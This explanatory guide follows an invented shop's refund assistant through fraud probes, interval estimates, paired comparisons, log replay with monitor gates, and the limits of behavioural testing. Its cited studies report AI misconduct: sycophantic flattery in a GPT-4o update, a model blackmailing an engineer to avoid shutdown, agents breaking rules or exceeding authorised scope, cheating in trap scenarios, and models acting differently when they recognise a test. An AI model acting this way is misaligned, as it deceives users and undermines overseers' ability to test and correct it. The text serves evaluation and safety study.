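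Version A's 30 failures cluster in three stories: 16 come from the double refund, 11 from the message disguised as a manager's order and three from a customer who quotes an old returns policy. The other 37 stories never worked. Treating each story's failure rate as one observation gives a standard error of about 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.27 if all the probes were independent. The interval then runs from zero to roughly 3.4%. This calculation is rough because so few stories worked, but it reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow interval if the manager wants to know about fraud in general.

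NIST's *New Report* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a publication on this problem finalized in February 2026. It separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on similar questions in general. In the shop's case, the first is how often version A fails these 2,000 probes, and the second is how often it would fail on comparable lies that nobody has written yet. Estimates of the second are always less certain because they also depend on which questions ended up in the test. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark can therefore be poor grounds for expecting a difference on other similar questions.

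The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation divided by √*n*, suits estimates of performance on the wider set of questions a benchmark represents. It overstates the uncertainty about performance on the exact benchmark. Readers can't tell whether the confidence interval is right unless evaluators state which of the two they are estimating.

NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. For the shop, a simple one would be

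log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + story effect + probe effect,

where *p* is the chance that a particular probe works, *a* is the assistant's general weakness, and the two effects allow for stories and wordings that work unusually well or badly. The method estimates all of these together. NIST tried mixed models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and got similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The price is a longer list of assumptions, which the evaluator has to disclose and check.

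Mixed models also show where the variation comes from. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models tended to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to a given logic problem changed more from run to run. A developer could look for the particular table problems that cause trouble, but rerunning the logic problems would turn up different failures each time.

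Version B had no failures, so the method has almost no information from which to estimate the effects and is of little use. It is better to report the simple bounds, along with the number of stories.

The grader may also have missed some promises of money. The person who read a random 200 of the replies it had passed found none, but by the same formula, up to 1.5% of the passed replies could still contain one. This uncertainty doesn't apply to payments, because no language model grades them.

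### A sample entry

The entry below covers the invented shop's hostile probes. A careful employee could write it in perhaps an hour if the testers kept notes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether a customer who can only type messages can get a refund, or the promise of one, that isn't due |
| Limit set before testing | No release if more than 0.5% of the probes succeed |
| System | Version B, identified by the hash of its configuration, with version A for comparison. The supplier identifies the language model by name and version number; the shop can't confirm this |
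| Conditions | Permission to issue refunds switched on; a copy of the order records; one try per probe |
| Probes | 2,000, made from 40 stories by a payment fraud investigator, with 50 versions of each. Typical example: a customer reports a lost parcel that the courier has a signature for |
| Grading | A program checks payments and a language model checks for promises. A person read every flagged reply and a random 200 of the others, and found no missed promise |
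| Result for version A | 30 failures, 1.5%. 95% interval: 1.1% to 2.1% if the probes are independent, roughly 0% to 3.4% allowing for shared stories. Double refund 16, disguised manager's order 11, old returns policy 3 |
| Result for version B | No failures. 95% upper bound: 0.15% if the probes are independent, 7.2% if each story counts once. For promises, the human check alone supports no bound lower than 1.5% |
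| Human comparison | None; it would take staff about 100 hours |
| Withheld from the public | 39 of the 40 stories. A fraud specialist at the payment company read all 40 and signed a statement that they cover the common kinds of refund fraud and that the published example is typical |
| Disagreement | The investigator considers 40 stories too few |
| Time to consider the results | Four working days before the release decision |
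| Claim | Version B made no wrongful payment in one run of these 2,000 probes, and the graders found no wrongful promise |

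## Recording the system before and after a change

The invented shop's record identifies version B by a hash. The record also has to describe both versions in words, because a hash doesn't show what the shop changed after testing version A and can't be used to rebuild either version a year later.

### The fields of a system state

| Field | Entry for version B | What a reader couldn't tell without it |
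|---|---|---|
| Model, version and host | The supplier's name and version number; runs on the supplier's computers | Whether a different score comes from a different model |
| Instructions | Full text, as revised after the first test | What the assistant had been told about lost parcels |
| Tools | Order search, refund payment, reply to customer | Which kinds of harm were possible at all |
| Permissions | May pay refunds without a person's approval | Whether "no wrongful payments" reflects good judgement or no power to pay |
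| Retrieval sources | The returns policy in force on the test date; the copy of the order records as it stood when the test began | Whether a refund broke the policy that the assistant had read |
| Safeguards | Refund-checking step switched on | Whether the model or the check stopped a fraud |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limit, how much of the conversation the model sees | Whether a later run used the same conditions |
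| Date | First and last day of the run | Which of the supplier's updates came before the test |

A model's name and version can stay the same while the product gets worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, complained for weeks in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how much a model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep replies short. None of these changes affected programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. A test of "Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" in February and another on 1 April would have examined two different systems, and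 a reader could have told them apart only by the recorded settings and dates.

The host's software can matter as much. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared models with compressed copies of themselves. One large model scored 57.2% and its compressed copy 17.7%. When the researchers spot-checked the copy with different serving software, the drop was much smaller, which suggested a bug in the original software. If they hadn't known which software served the model, they could easily have blamed the compression.

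A record of retrieval sources needs more than a list of documents. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a format for recording the evidence behind AI answers and report tests of their own organisation's software. In 118 of 221 selected cases, the software cut out the passage containing the answer before the text reached the model. After a repair, the passage reached the model every time. A reader who had only a list of the documents searched could have blamed the model for not using a passage it never received.

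Ozturk and Aydiner also report that they can no longer use their comparison of two model sizes, because they found a fault in the scoring program and hadn't kept the outputs to score again. A record should therefore include the outputs as well as the results. Their format also requires unknown values to be marked as unknown, with a reason, and never entered as zero or a default. The shop doesn't know whether its supplier compresses the language model, so it writes "not disclosed by the supplier" in that field.

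Even a complete list doesn't determine what the system will output. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times with randomness set to zero, produced 80 different replies. The replies became identical only when the experimenters changed the software so that other requests processed at the same time couldn't affect the calculation.

### What a comparison can show

With both states on record, the shop can compare them. What it learns depends on which fields differ.

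Testing a system with and without a safeguard, while keeping everything else the same, measures what the safeguard contributes. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent in an isolated computer environment with and without a gate that refuses risky commands. The agent broke the rules in 34% of runs without the gate and in 17% with it. The 17% figure alone doesn't show how often the agent would break the rules if the gate failed. The shop can run the same test on version B's refund check. If version B paid 12 of the 2,000 dishonest customers with the check switched off, the manager would know that the new instructions alone don't solve the problem, and that the assistant shouldn't run while the check is out of order.

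Comparing a system before and after a repair tests whether the repair worked, if nothing else changed. Version B contains two repairs, so comparing it with version A measures their combined effect. Separating their effects requires the extra run with the check off. Anthropic similarly separated the effects of its instructions by removing one line at a time and retesting.

A new release may differ from the old one in its model, training, instructions and tools. Comparing the two releases is the most relevant comparison for customers, who will get all the changes together, but a worse score doesn't show what caused it.

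Each comparison needs results from both versions. Version B's clean record on the 37 stories that never fooled version A is reassuring about fraud, but it isn't evidence that the repair worked. Readers can see this only if they also have version A's results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI compared an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, with the previous release and decided to ship it. It soon reversed that decision because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how the update passed its checks.

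The offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and measured their reactions. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were thinking more of tone and style, since the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. No other test in the release process measured sycophancy either, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

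OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had responded well and the numbers were favourable, although a few experts were uneasy. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

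The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured approval, and people tend to approve of a model that flatters them. A larger trial would only have made the misleading result look more certain. The update's training had a similar weakness because it used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, so the company needed a test that could detect the harm they did together.

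On Sunday night, ChatGPT was running the new model with revised instructions, a third system state that a history of model versions alone would omit. The withdrawal also depended on the old version still being available to run, so an organisation needs to preserve the earlier system itself as well as a description of it.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the warnings are qualitative and A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers before some launches, and promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's account contains no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how good the results looked or how strong the warning was, but a verification record could preserve the results and the warning.

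### Choosing what to retest

The shop first has to rerun the 30 hostile probes that worked on version A. A good result on them will make the repair look more effective than it is, for two reasons.

The failure count can fall by chance. Suppose that 150 of an assistant's probes each cause a failure one time in five. A single run will produce about 30 failures. If the testers rerun only those 30 probes on the same assistant, about six will cause failures again, an apparent drop of 80% without any repair. The shop avoids this by running all 2,000 probes on both versions. If it could repeat only the 30, it would have to repeat them on version A as well.

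The other reason is that the programmer read those 30 conversations before writing the new instructions. An instruction never to refund a lost parcel twice will probably prevent the double refund in every recorded case, but it may not prevent one when a customer asks for the second payment as a gesture of goodwill.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an Anthropic model from misconduct such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained it on thousands of invented scenarios that resembled the test for this misconduct. The rate of misconduct on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the model's example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. But this direct training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits based on other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky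 because it makes misconduct harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

They had more success with examples unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on these examples produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents affected behaviour on tests close to their content, but on tests where the model acted as an agent, the trained models were indistinguishable from one without the extra training. Both studies concern training, which the shop doesn't do, but a programmer who writes instructions from 30 transcripts can similarly fit them too closely to those transcripts.

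The shop therefore needs fresh variants. The investigator, who hasn't seen the new instructions, writes 20 new versions of each of the three stories that worked. If version B resists all 60, the upper bound on its failure rate for such variants is about 5%, by the same formula. If one of them works and the programmer revises the instructions in response, the 60 variants have influenced the design, and the next retest needs new ones.

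The remaining tests check whether the change harmed anything it wasn't meant to affect. Anthropic's instruction to keep replies short limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm from it. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

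When a refund assistant has just been made stricter, the most likely harm is to honest customers, so the shop runs its 1,000 legitimate requests on both versions. It also checks again whether the assistant discloses other people's orders, because the new instructions to examine claims closely may lead it to quote the records it has examined.

### Pairing the outcomes

Version A refused 40 of the 1,000 legitimate requests and version B refused 70. The two averages, 4% and 7%, suggest that 30 more customers would be turned away. Because both versions received the same requests, the shop can also match the outcomes:

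| | Version B serves | Version B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A serves | 910 | 50 | 960 |
| Version A refuses | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The repair changed the outcome for 70 requests. Version B refused 50 that version A had served, and served 20 that version A had refused.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, is a standard way to judge whether such a difference could be chance. If the two versions were equally good overall, a request whose outcome changed would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, so about 35 of the 70 would be new refusals. With *b* new refusals and *c* newly served requests, the test statistic is

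(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (50 − 20)² / 70 ≈ 12.9.

If the versions were equally good, a value this large would occur with probability *p* of about 0.0003. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 0.0004. The increase in refusals is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 930 requests with the same outcome don't enter the formula. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls the changed cases "fixes" and "breaks", and gives an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 tasks and breaks one. Accuracy rises by 35 percentage points, but the evidence comes from only the nine changed tasks, and *p* is no lower than about 0.04.

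Someone who had only the two averages would have to treat them as results from separate groups of customers, and the same 4% and 7% would give a *p* of about 0.003, ten times the value from the paired results. Ignoring the pairing can lose even more precision. Kübler and colleagues calculate that in typical comparisons between a model and its compressed copy, it makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is, so real damage may be mistaken for noise.

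The averages also hide which customers are affected. All three rows below go from 40 refusals to 70:

| Newly refused | Newly served | Refused by both | McNemar statistic | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 40 | 30.0 | below 0.0001 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 12.9 | 0.0003 |
| 70 | 40 | 0 | 8.2 | 0.004 |

In the top row, the repair helped nobody and turned away 30 more people. In the bottom row, it helped every customer whom version A had wrongly refused but created a new problem for 70 others. A programmer would respond differently to these two results. If 40 requests had changed in each direction, the two versions would have the same average and the test statistic would be zero, even though they treated 80 customers differently.

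Some outcomes change for reasons unrelated to the repair. When Kübler and colleagues ran a small open model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of the outcomes changed, and using other hardware or serving software raised the figure to as much as 2.8%. These changes roughly cancelled out. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Two compressed configurations changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the outcomes, but accuracy was essentially unaffected in one and fell by 0.8 percentage points in the other, where the test gave clear evidence that the drop was real. The invented shop can use its repeated runs of 100 probes to estimate how often its own assistant's outcomes change without a repair.

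The test assumes that the requests are independent. If the shop had made its 1,000 requests from a few dozen templates, as it did with the hostile stories, the true *p* would be larger than 0.0003. The test also treats every refusal as equally bad, so the shop still has to read the 50 new ones, which it can find only because it paired the results. If 35 of them concern parcels that really were lost, the programmer knows which instruction to rewrite.

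A company that retests often can save money by dropping probes whose outcomes rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found that it answered nearly half of them correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The remaining questions still accounted for 1,662 of the 1,864 outcomes that changed in one compressed version of the model. However, a shortened set can't be used to estimate the overall refusal rate, and it may miss a repair that breaks something previously reliable.

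### Replaying logged cases

Zhao and colleagues work out how far a company can use logs from an agent already in use to predict what a proposed change would do. In their main example, an agent carries out tasks by issuing computer commands, and a second model, the monitor, gives each command a risk score. A gate can run a command, stop the whole task, or refuse the command and let the agent try something else. The logs come from a period when every command ran, and the company is considering a stricter gate.

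The method is to replay each logged task, applying the old and new rules to the recorded inputs until they first disagree. There are three possible results:

- The rules never disagree. The recorded outcome then holds for the changed system too.
- The new gate stops the task. No log contains such a stop, so the company has to declare how it will count one. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task, keep any harm and cost that came before it, and assume no harm afterwards.
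- The new gate refuses a command and the agent carries on. The log can't show what an agent would do after a refusal it never received. The company needs similar cases from elsewhere in the log, a rerun from a saved copy of the system at that point, or a range running from the best possible outcome to the worst.

Replay assumes that nothing changes except the gate and that the agent does not behave differently because it expects the gate. Version B violates the first assumption because the model reads new instructions before its first reply, so any conversation may diverge from that point. The shop could use version A's logs to predict the effect of adding the refund check alone, at least up to the first refund that the check would block.

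The details a log must preserve depend on the change. For example, if a logged task has four commands with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, a new gate that stops anything above 0.94 would end the task at the third command. The gate would have prevented harm done at the fourth command but not at the second. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the task, it is impossible to tell whether the gate would have prevented it. Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't help.

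Zhao and colleagues used 300 logged tasks to measure the effect of leaving the harm at each step out of the record. They could certify that a stopping gate would keep the harm rate at or below 6.4% when the record included this harm, but only 15.9% when it didn't. Their replay also needed the monitor's scores, the cost of each step and the final outcome. To rerun the agent as well, a company needs the agent's exact inputs, the random seeds and the way the model was served. It doesn't need the gate's past decisions, which anyone can recompute from the scores.

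The main demonstration used a log of 7,200 tasks to assess two gates that refuse commands and let the agent retry. The researchers decided beforehand to approve a gate only if the harm rate was at most 25% and the task success rate at least 37%, allowing for sampling error. They reran only the tasks that each gate would have interrupted, starting from saved states, and finalized their predictions before looking at the results of live tests of the gates.

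| | Milder gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the gate would refuse something | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, from the log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in the live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, from reruns and from the live test | Reject | Approve |

The log alone wasn't enough to make either decision, since both ranges include 25%. Treating each refusal as the end of the task puts the milder gate's harm rate just under 25%, so a company that relied on that figure would approve a gate that failed the live test. The reruns needed about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions, not counting the calls used to make the log.

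Replay worked least well when the model was replaced. The original model reproduced all 99 logged tasks under matching conditions, but the new model, given the same inputs, reproduced none. A company that changes its model therefore has to run new tests because it can't use replay to carry over its old results.

The starting state also affected the results. In one experiment, an agent that took over another agent's workspace broke the rules in 11.5% of runs. The same agent broke them in 17.8% of runs when tested alone in a clean workspace, and in just under 12% when tested in a saved copy of the used workspace. An assistant tested on tidy order records may also behave differently on records that another program has half updated, so the shop's list of fields includes the state of the records when the test began.

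These results come from one family of open models, mostly in a simulated computer environment, with some trials in a fictional airline's booking system. The agents weren't trying to evade the gate. The assumption that a stopped task does no further harm is untested. In all four comparisons between reruns and live tests of retry gates, the harm rate was slightly higher in the live tests, though within the margin set in advance.

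Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the agent about the stopping gate. The gate ended 181 of 400 tasks when they announced it in the agent's instructions, compared with 153 when they didn't. Replay of the earlier logs had underestimated the number of stops. The harm rate was 10 tasks in 400 either way. The experiment can't show whether the agent responded to the meaning of the announcement or merely to the different wording of the prompt.

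## What passing behavioural tests cannot show

Version B of the invented shop's assistant made no wrongful payment in 2,000 hostile probes. The bounds in the record allow for chance in which probes were selected, but they don't cover situations that the shop's way of making probes could never have produced. The assistant may meet some of those situations after release.

### Two assistants with the same transcripts

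Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper from 2026, turns this worry into a formal argument. It concerns histories, meaning everything that has happened in an interaction up to a given moment. Suppose the shop starts selling gift vouchers after the tests, so that no tested history contains an order paid for with one. The argument then runs as follows:

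1. The manager wants to certify that the assistant will pay wrongly in at most 0.5% of conversations after release.
2. Voucher orders will come up in 2% of those conversations, but the tests can't reach them.
3. Imagine two assistants. The safe one never pays wrongly. The unsafe one copies it in every history the tests can reach, but pays twice on every voucher order, so it fails in 2% of conversations.
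4. Under testing, the two assistants produce any given set of transcripts with the same probability.
5. Any rule that approves or rejects an assistant from its transcripts therefore approves both equally often. A rule that passes the safe assistant 95% of the time also passes the unsafe one 95% of the time.

More probes of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better grader or a cleverer statistical method.

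The argument applies only if the shop can't already rule out the unsafe assistant. Liu doesn't show that real models behave this way. Most people would guess that version B treats voucher orders much like card orders, and they may be right, but their guess doesn't come from the transcripts. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers readers who find such examples unrealistic by asking how they know current models are different.

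Liu shows that if the tests can reach the bad histories but seldom do, the number of test conversations needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the chance that one conversation reaches them. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the shop's 2,000 probes would have an 18% chance of including even one voucher order. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 probes.

Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. He also calculates how wrong an estimate of the risk can be. For an evaluator who samples *m* test cases at random, the average error in the worst case is at least

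(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*,

where δ is the share of the dangerous cases in real use and *L* is the difference in failure rate between the safe and unsafe systems on those cases. With δ at 2%, *L* at 1 and the other numbers as before, the error is at least 0.4 percentage points, almost as large as the shop's whole limit of 0.5%. This is a bound for the worst case, and Srivastava cautions that it doesn't imply that typical trained models contain such a trigger.

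### Assumptions that a record can state

A bridge assumption links the tested histories to the histories that will occur in use. Liu says this link can come from, for example, wider tests, restrictions on the system or trusted non-behavioural evidence.

The shop could widen its tests by adding voucher orders. It could also restrict the system, for instance by making the payment software reject a second refund for the same order number. The unsafe assistant then couldn't refund an order twice, even in an untested history. The manager would be relying on a few lines of ordinary code, which a programmer can inspect.

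Other assumptions are harder to turn into code. AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) divides them into task assumptions, about whether a test reproduces the conditions of use, and outcome assumptions, about whether it measures what matters. A medical test made of single questions relies on a task assumption if real patients hold long conversations. A test that grades a model's advice relies on an outcome assumption, because a patient's health depends on what they do with the advice. Checking an outcome assumption requires experiments with real people.

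The shop also relies on its supplier to identify the model. *The name is not the model* reports a case where this would have failed, because a safety result for one route to a model did not hold for another route that used the same name. The tests could not identify the cause of the difference, and they did not show that either provider had acted deceptively.

The invented shop could state its assumptions like this:

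| Assumption | What would support it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' claims resemble the 40 stories in length, language and subject | A sample of past correspondence with human staff | Fraudsters invent new stories once they know the assistant |
| A correct reply settles the complaint | A trial with real customers | Honest customers misunderstand the reply and give up |
| The supplier keeps serving the tested model under the same name | A term in the contract; a weekly rerun of 100 fixed probes | The supplier sends requests by another route |
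| The assistant behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test | Runs with and without signs of testing; evidence from the model's internals | The assistant is more careful when it recognises a test |

### Evaluation awareness

The last row concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may mention this in its reasoning or answer, or the recognition may be detectable only in its internal computations. Awareness doesn't undermine the test if the model's behaviour stays the same. If the behaviour changes, the model acts differently in the test than in real use, however closely the test prompts imitate those of customers.

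The problem already affected published results in 2025. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it didn't report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that they were tests, and the company didn't trust its behaviour in them to be representative.

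In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but the company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the latest figures, which are for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals review each transcript from its automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts of the model's internals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The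 result also bears on Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

The 43% is a share of artificial audit conversations, so it doesn't show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, or which way the choices went. The blogger mainly complains that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour, which leaves readers unsure how much to discount the audit's results.

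In a small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a scenario built to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

The researcher calls the findings very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and this comparison used a single scenario. The added line may also have acted as a warning. The same post reports that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most scenarios of a benchmark made of such temptations, yet exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. A low cheating rate in recognisable traps may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other work.

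Developers have begun to attach this caution to good results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

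The invented shop can run a modest check by giving version B 200 of its hostile probes twice, once unchanged and once with a sentence saying that this is a test. If version B fails only without the sentence, the manager has important evidence that it behaves better when told it is being tested. If the results are the same, version B may be consistent, or it may have recognised the test both times.

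### The dispute over behavioural assurance

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that regulators increasingly expect evidence for claims that testing a model's outputs cannot support. They name three: that a model has no hidden objectives, that it resists the early steps towards a loss of human control, and that its capacity for catastrophic harm stays within bounds. Their survey covers 21 laws, codes and other instruments.

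The core of Seth and Sankarapu's reasoning resembles Liu's. A model that conceals a hidden objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Skilled testers may provoke more failures, but if they find none, they still can't tell the two apart. A safety claim can be true and still be what Seth and Sankarapu call "fragile", meaning that an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or that the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

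On this view, behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, or to put bounds on its bias or its robustness to specified inputs. They are not enough to rule out deception or hidden objectives.

Aircraft and medical devices also go into service based on tests and safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu argue that these products differ from AI systems because physics and chemistry limit how they can fail, and engineers know their failures comparatively well. In Liu's terms, advanced AI doesn't yet have bridge assumptions as strong as aviation's.

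The paper's reading of the law is weaker than its argument about evidence. According to the paper, California's SB-53 explicitly requires a transparency report on catastrophic risk and prompt reports of critical incidents. The paper assumes from those duties that developers must also prove that hidden objectives are absent, but it accepts that a developer can comply without doing so. It checks only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. The argument about evidence doesn't depend on the legal reading, because it applies to any developer who writes "no hidden objectives" in a record.

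*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) proposes improving tests by studying an agent together with its environment and examining its actions, context and strategy as well as its final results. For the shop, that would mean watching which records version B opens and what it tries after a refusal. Such tests would cover more histories and find more failures, but a model that behaved differently only in situations they didn't cover would still pass.

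### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, using three methods. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) and predicts whether they carry a concept such as deception. The second is activation patching, which replaces the activations at one place in the model with those from a different input to see whether that place influences the behaviour. The third compares the model before and after safety training to see whether the relevant structure appeared during that training.

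They cite research in which classifiers caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is impressive, but if deception were very rare, most flags would still be false alarms, as with the shop's grader. They also cite an exercise in which teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for reading the model's internals clearly outperformed a team without access to the data, although the comparison doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the access.

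Evidence from a model's internals also depends on assumptions. A classifier trained on known examples of deception helps with new ones only if the model represents them in a similar way. Vishal Srivastava shows that a classifier with known error rates can remove the need to find a rare trigger by chance, but his method assumes samples from real use, and evaluators have only a substitute for those before release.

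The proposed trial would run in a secure enclave, with minimum scores fixed in advance and results published even if the evaluator couldn't reproduce the developer's findings. Seth and Sankarapu think the classifiers and small-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not yet feasible for models with 405 billion or more.

The trial would also cover only claims that an evaluator can check on a held-out set of examples, such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons". Ordinary tests can already measure refusals. The trial could show whether a refusal has a stable internal cause, which would be useful, but it would not settle whether the model has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their plan to be that it might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. They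 answer that agreement between three methods is less likely to happen by accident, and that regulators should narrow their demands if the trial fails.

### Bounded claims and monitoring in use

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence from a system's internals is valuable but should not be the condition for putting the system into use. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of what happens in their brains, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

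Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internals registered a hazard and how well its output reflected it. Finding the right knowledge inside a model therefore doesn't establish that the model will act on it. The study is less relevant to hidden objectives. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct source of evidence about those.

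They would authorise only particular uses, not a model in general, and each use would have to meet six conditions: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. If the invented shop met every condition except a way for customers to appeal, its overall score would be 0, even though its average would be 0.83.

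Such a system suits refunds, where mistakes get noticed and the shop can pay back what it owes. It is less reassuring about a rare catastrophe, because withdrawing permission afterwards doesn't undo the harm. The surgeon comparison is also weaker there, because a fault in a widely used model can appear in thousands of places at once, whereas a surgeon's lapse affects one operation. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Konrad and colleagues write mainly about defined uses such as medicine and credit, and Seth and Sankarapu restrict their argument to the most serious risks.

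For a defined use, the record can limit its claim to what the evidence covers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate as a lower bound on reliability at a stated confidence level, together with the bound's assumptions and scope. The scope includes the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the components connect. The certificate does not apply outside that scope, so it lapses when the model is upgraded.

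Monitoring can then check whether the assumptions still hold. Software engineers faced the same difficulty before language models. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016), Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can prove a component correct only under assumptions about its surroundings, which they can't confirm until those surroundings are fixed. The researchers therefore add a monitor that checks for violations at run time. They also verify the monitor, because it may receive input in a different format than the component does. The shop would have this problem if customers sent photographs and its monitor read only text.

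The shop limits its claim to written conversations in English about orders paid for by card. Its software passes all others, including those about vouchers, to a person. Each morning, staff compare the previous day's claims and payments with the assumptions in the record and switch off the assistant's permission to pay if something doesn't fit. The assistant can refund at most $1,000 a day without a person's approval, so a trick nobody imagined during testing could cost at most $2,000 before the review that follows its first day. That bound depends on the payment limit and an attentive reviewer, and very little on how version B behaved in the tests.

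### Which claims can rest on behaviour

Behaviour alone is enough to support claims that a system can do something and, if the grading was sound, claims about what happened in a test. Claims about other conversations also need an assumption, and claims that something is absent from the model also need another kind of evidence.

| Claim | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Version A can pay twice for one parcel | One full transcript and the system state |
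| Version B made no wrongful payment in these 2,000 probes | The logs of the run |
| Version B would seldom fail on new stories of the same kind | The test results, and the assumption that the 40 stories are a fair sample |
| Version B will pay wrongly in at most 0.5% of real conversations | The assumptions about customers, the served model and behaviour outside tests, with monitoring of those that staff can check |
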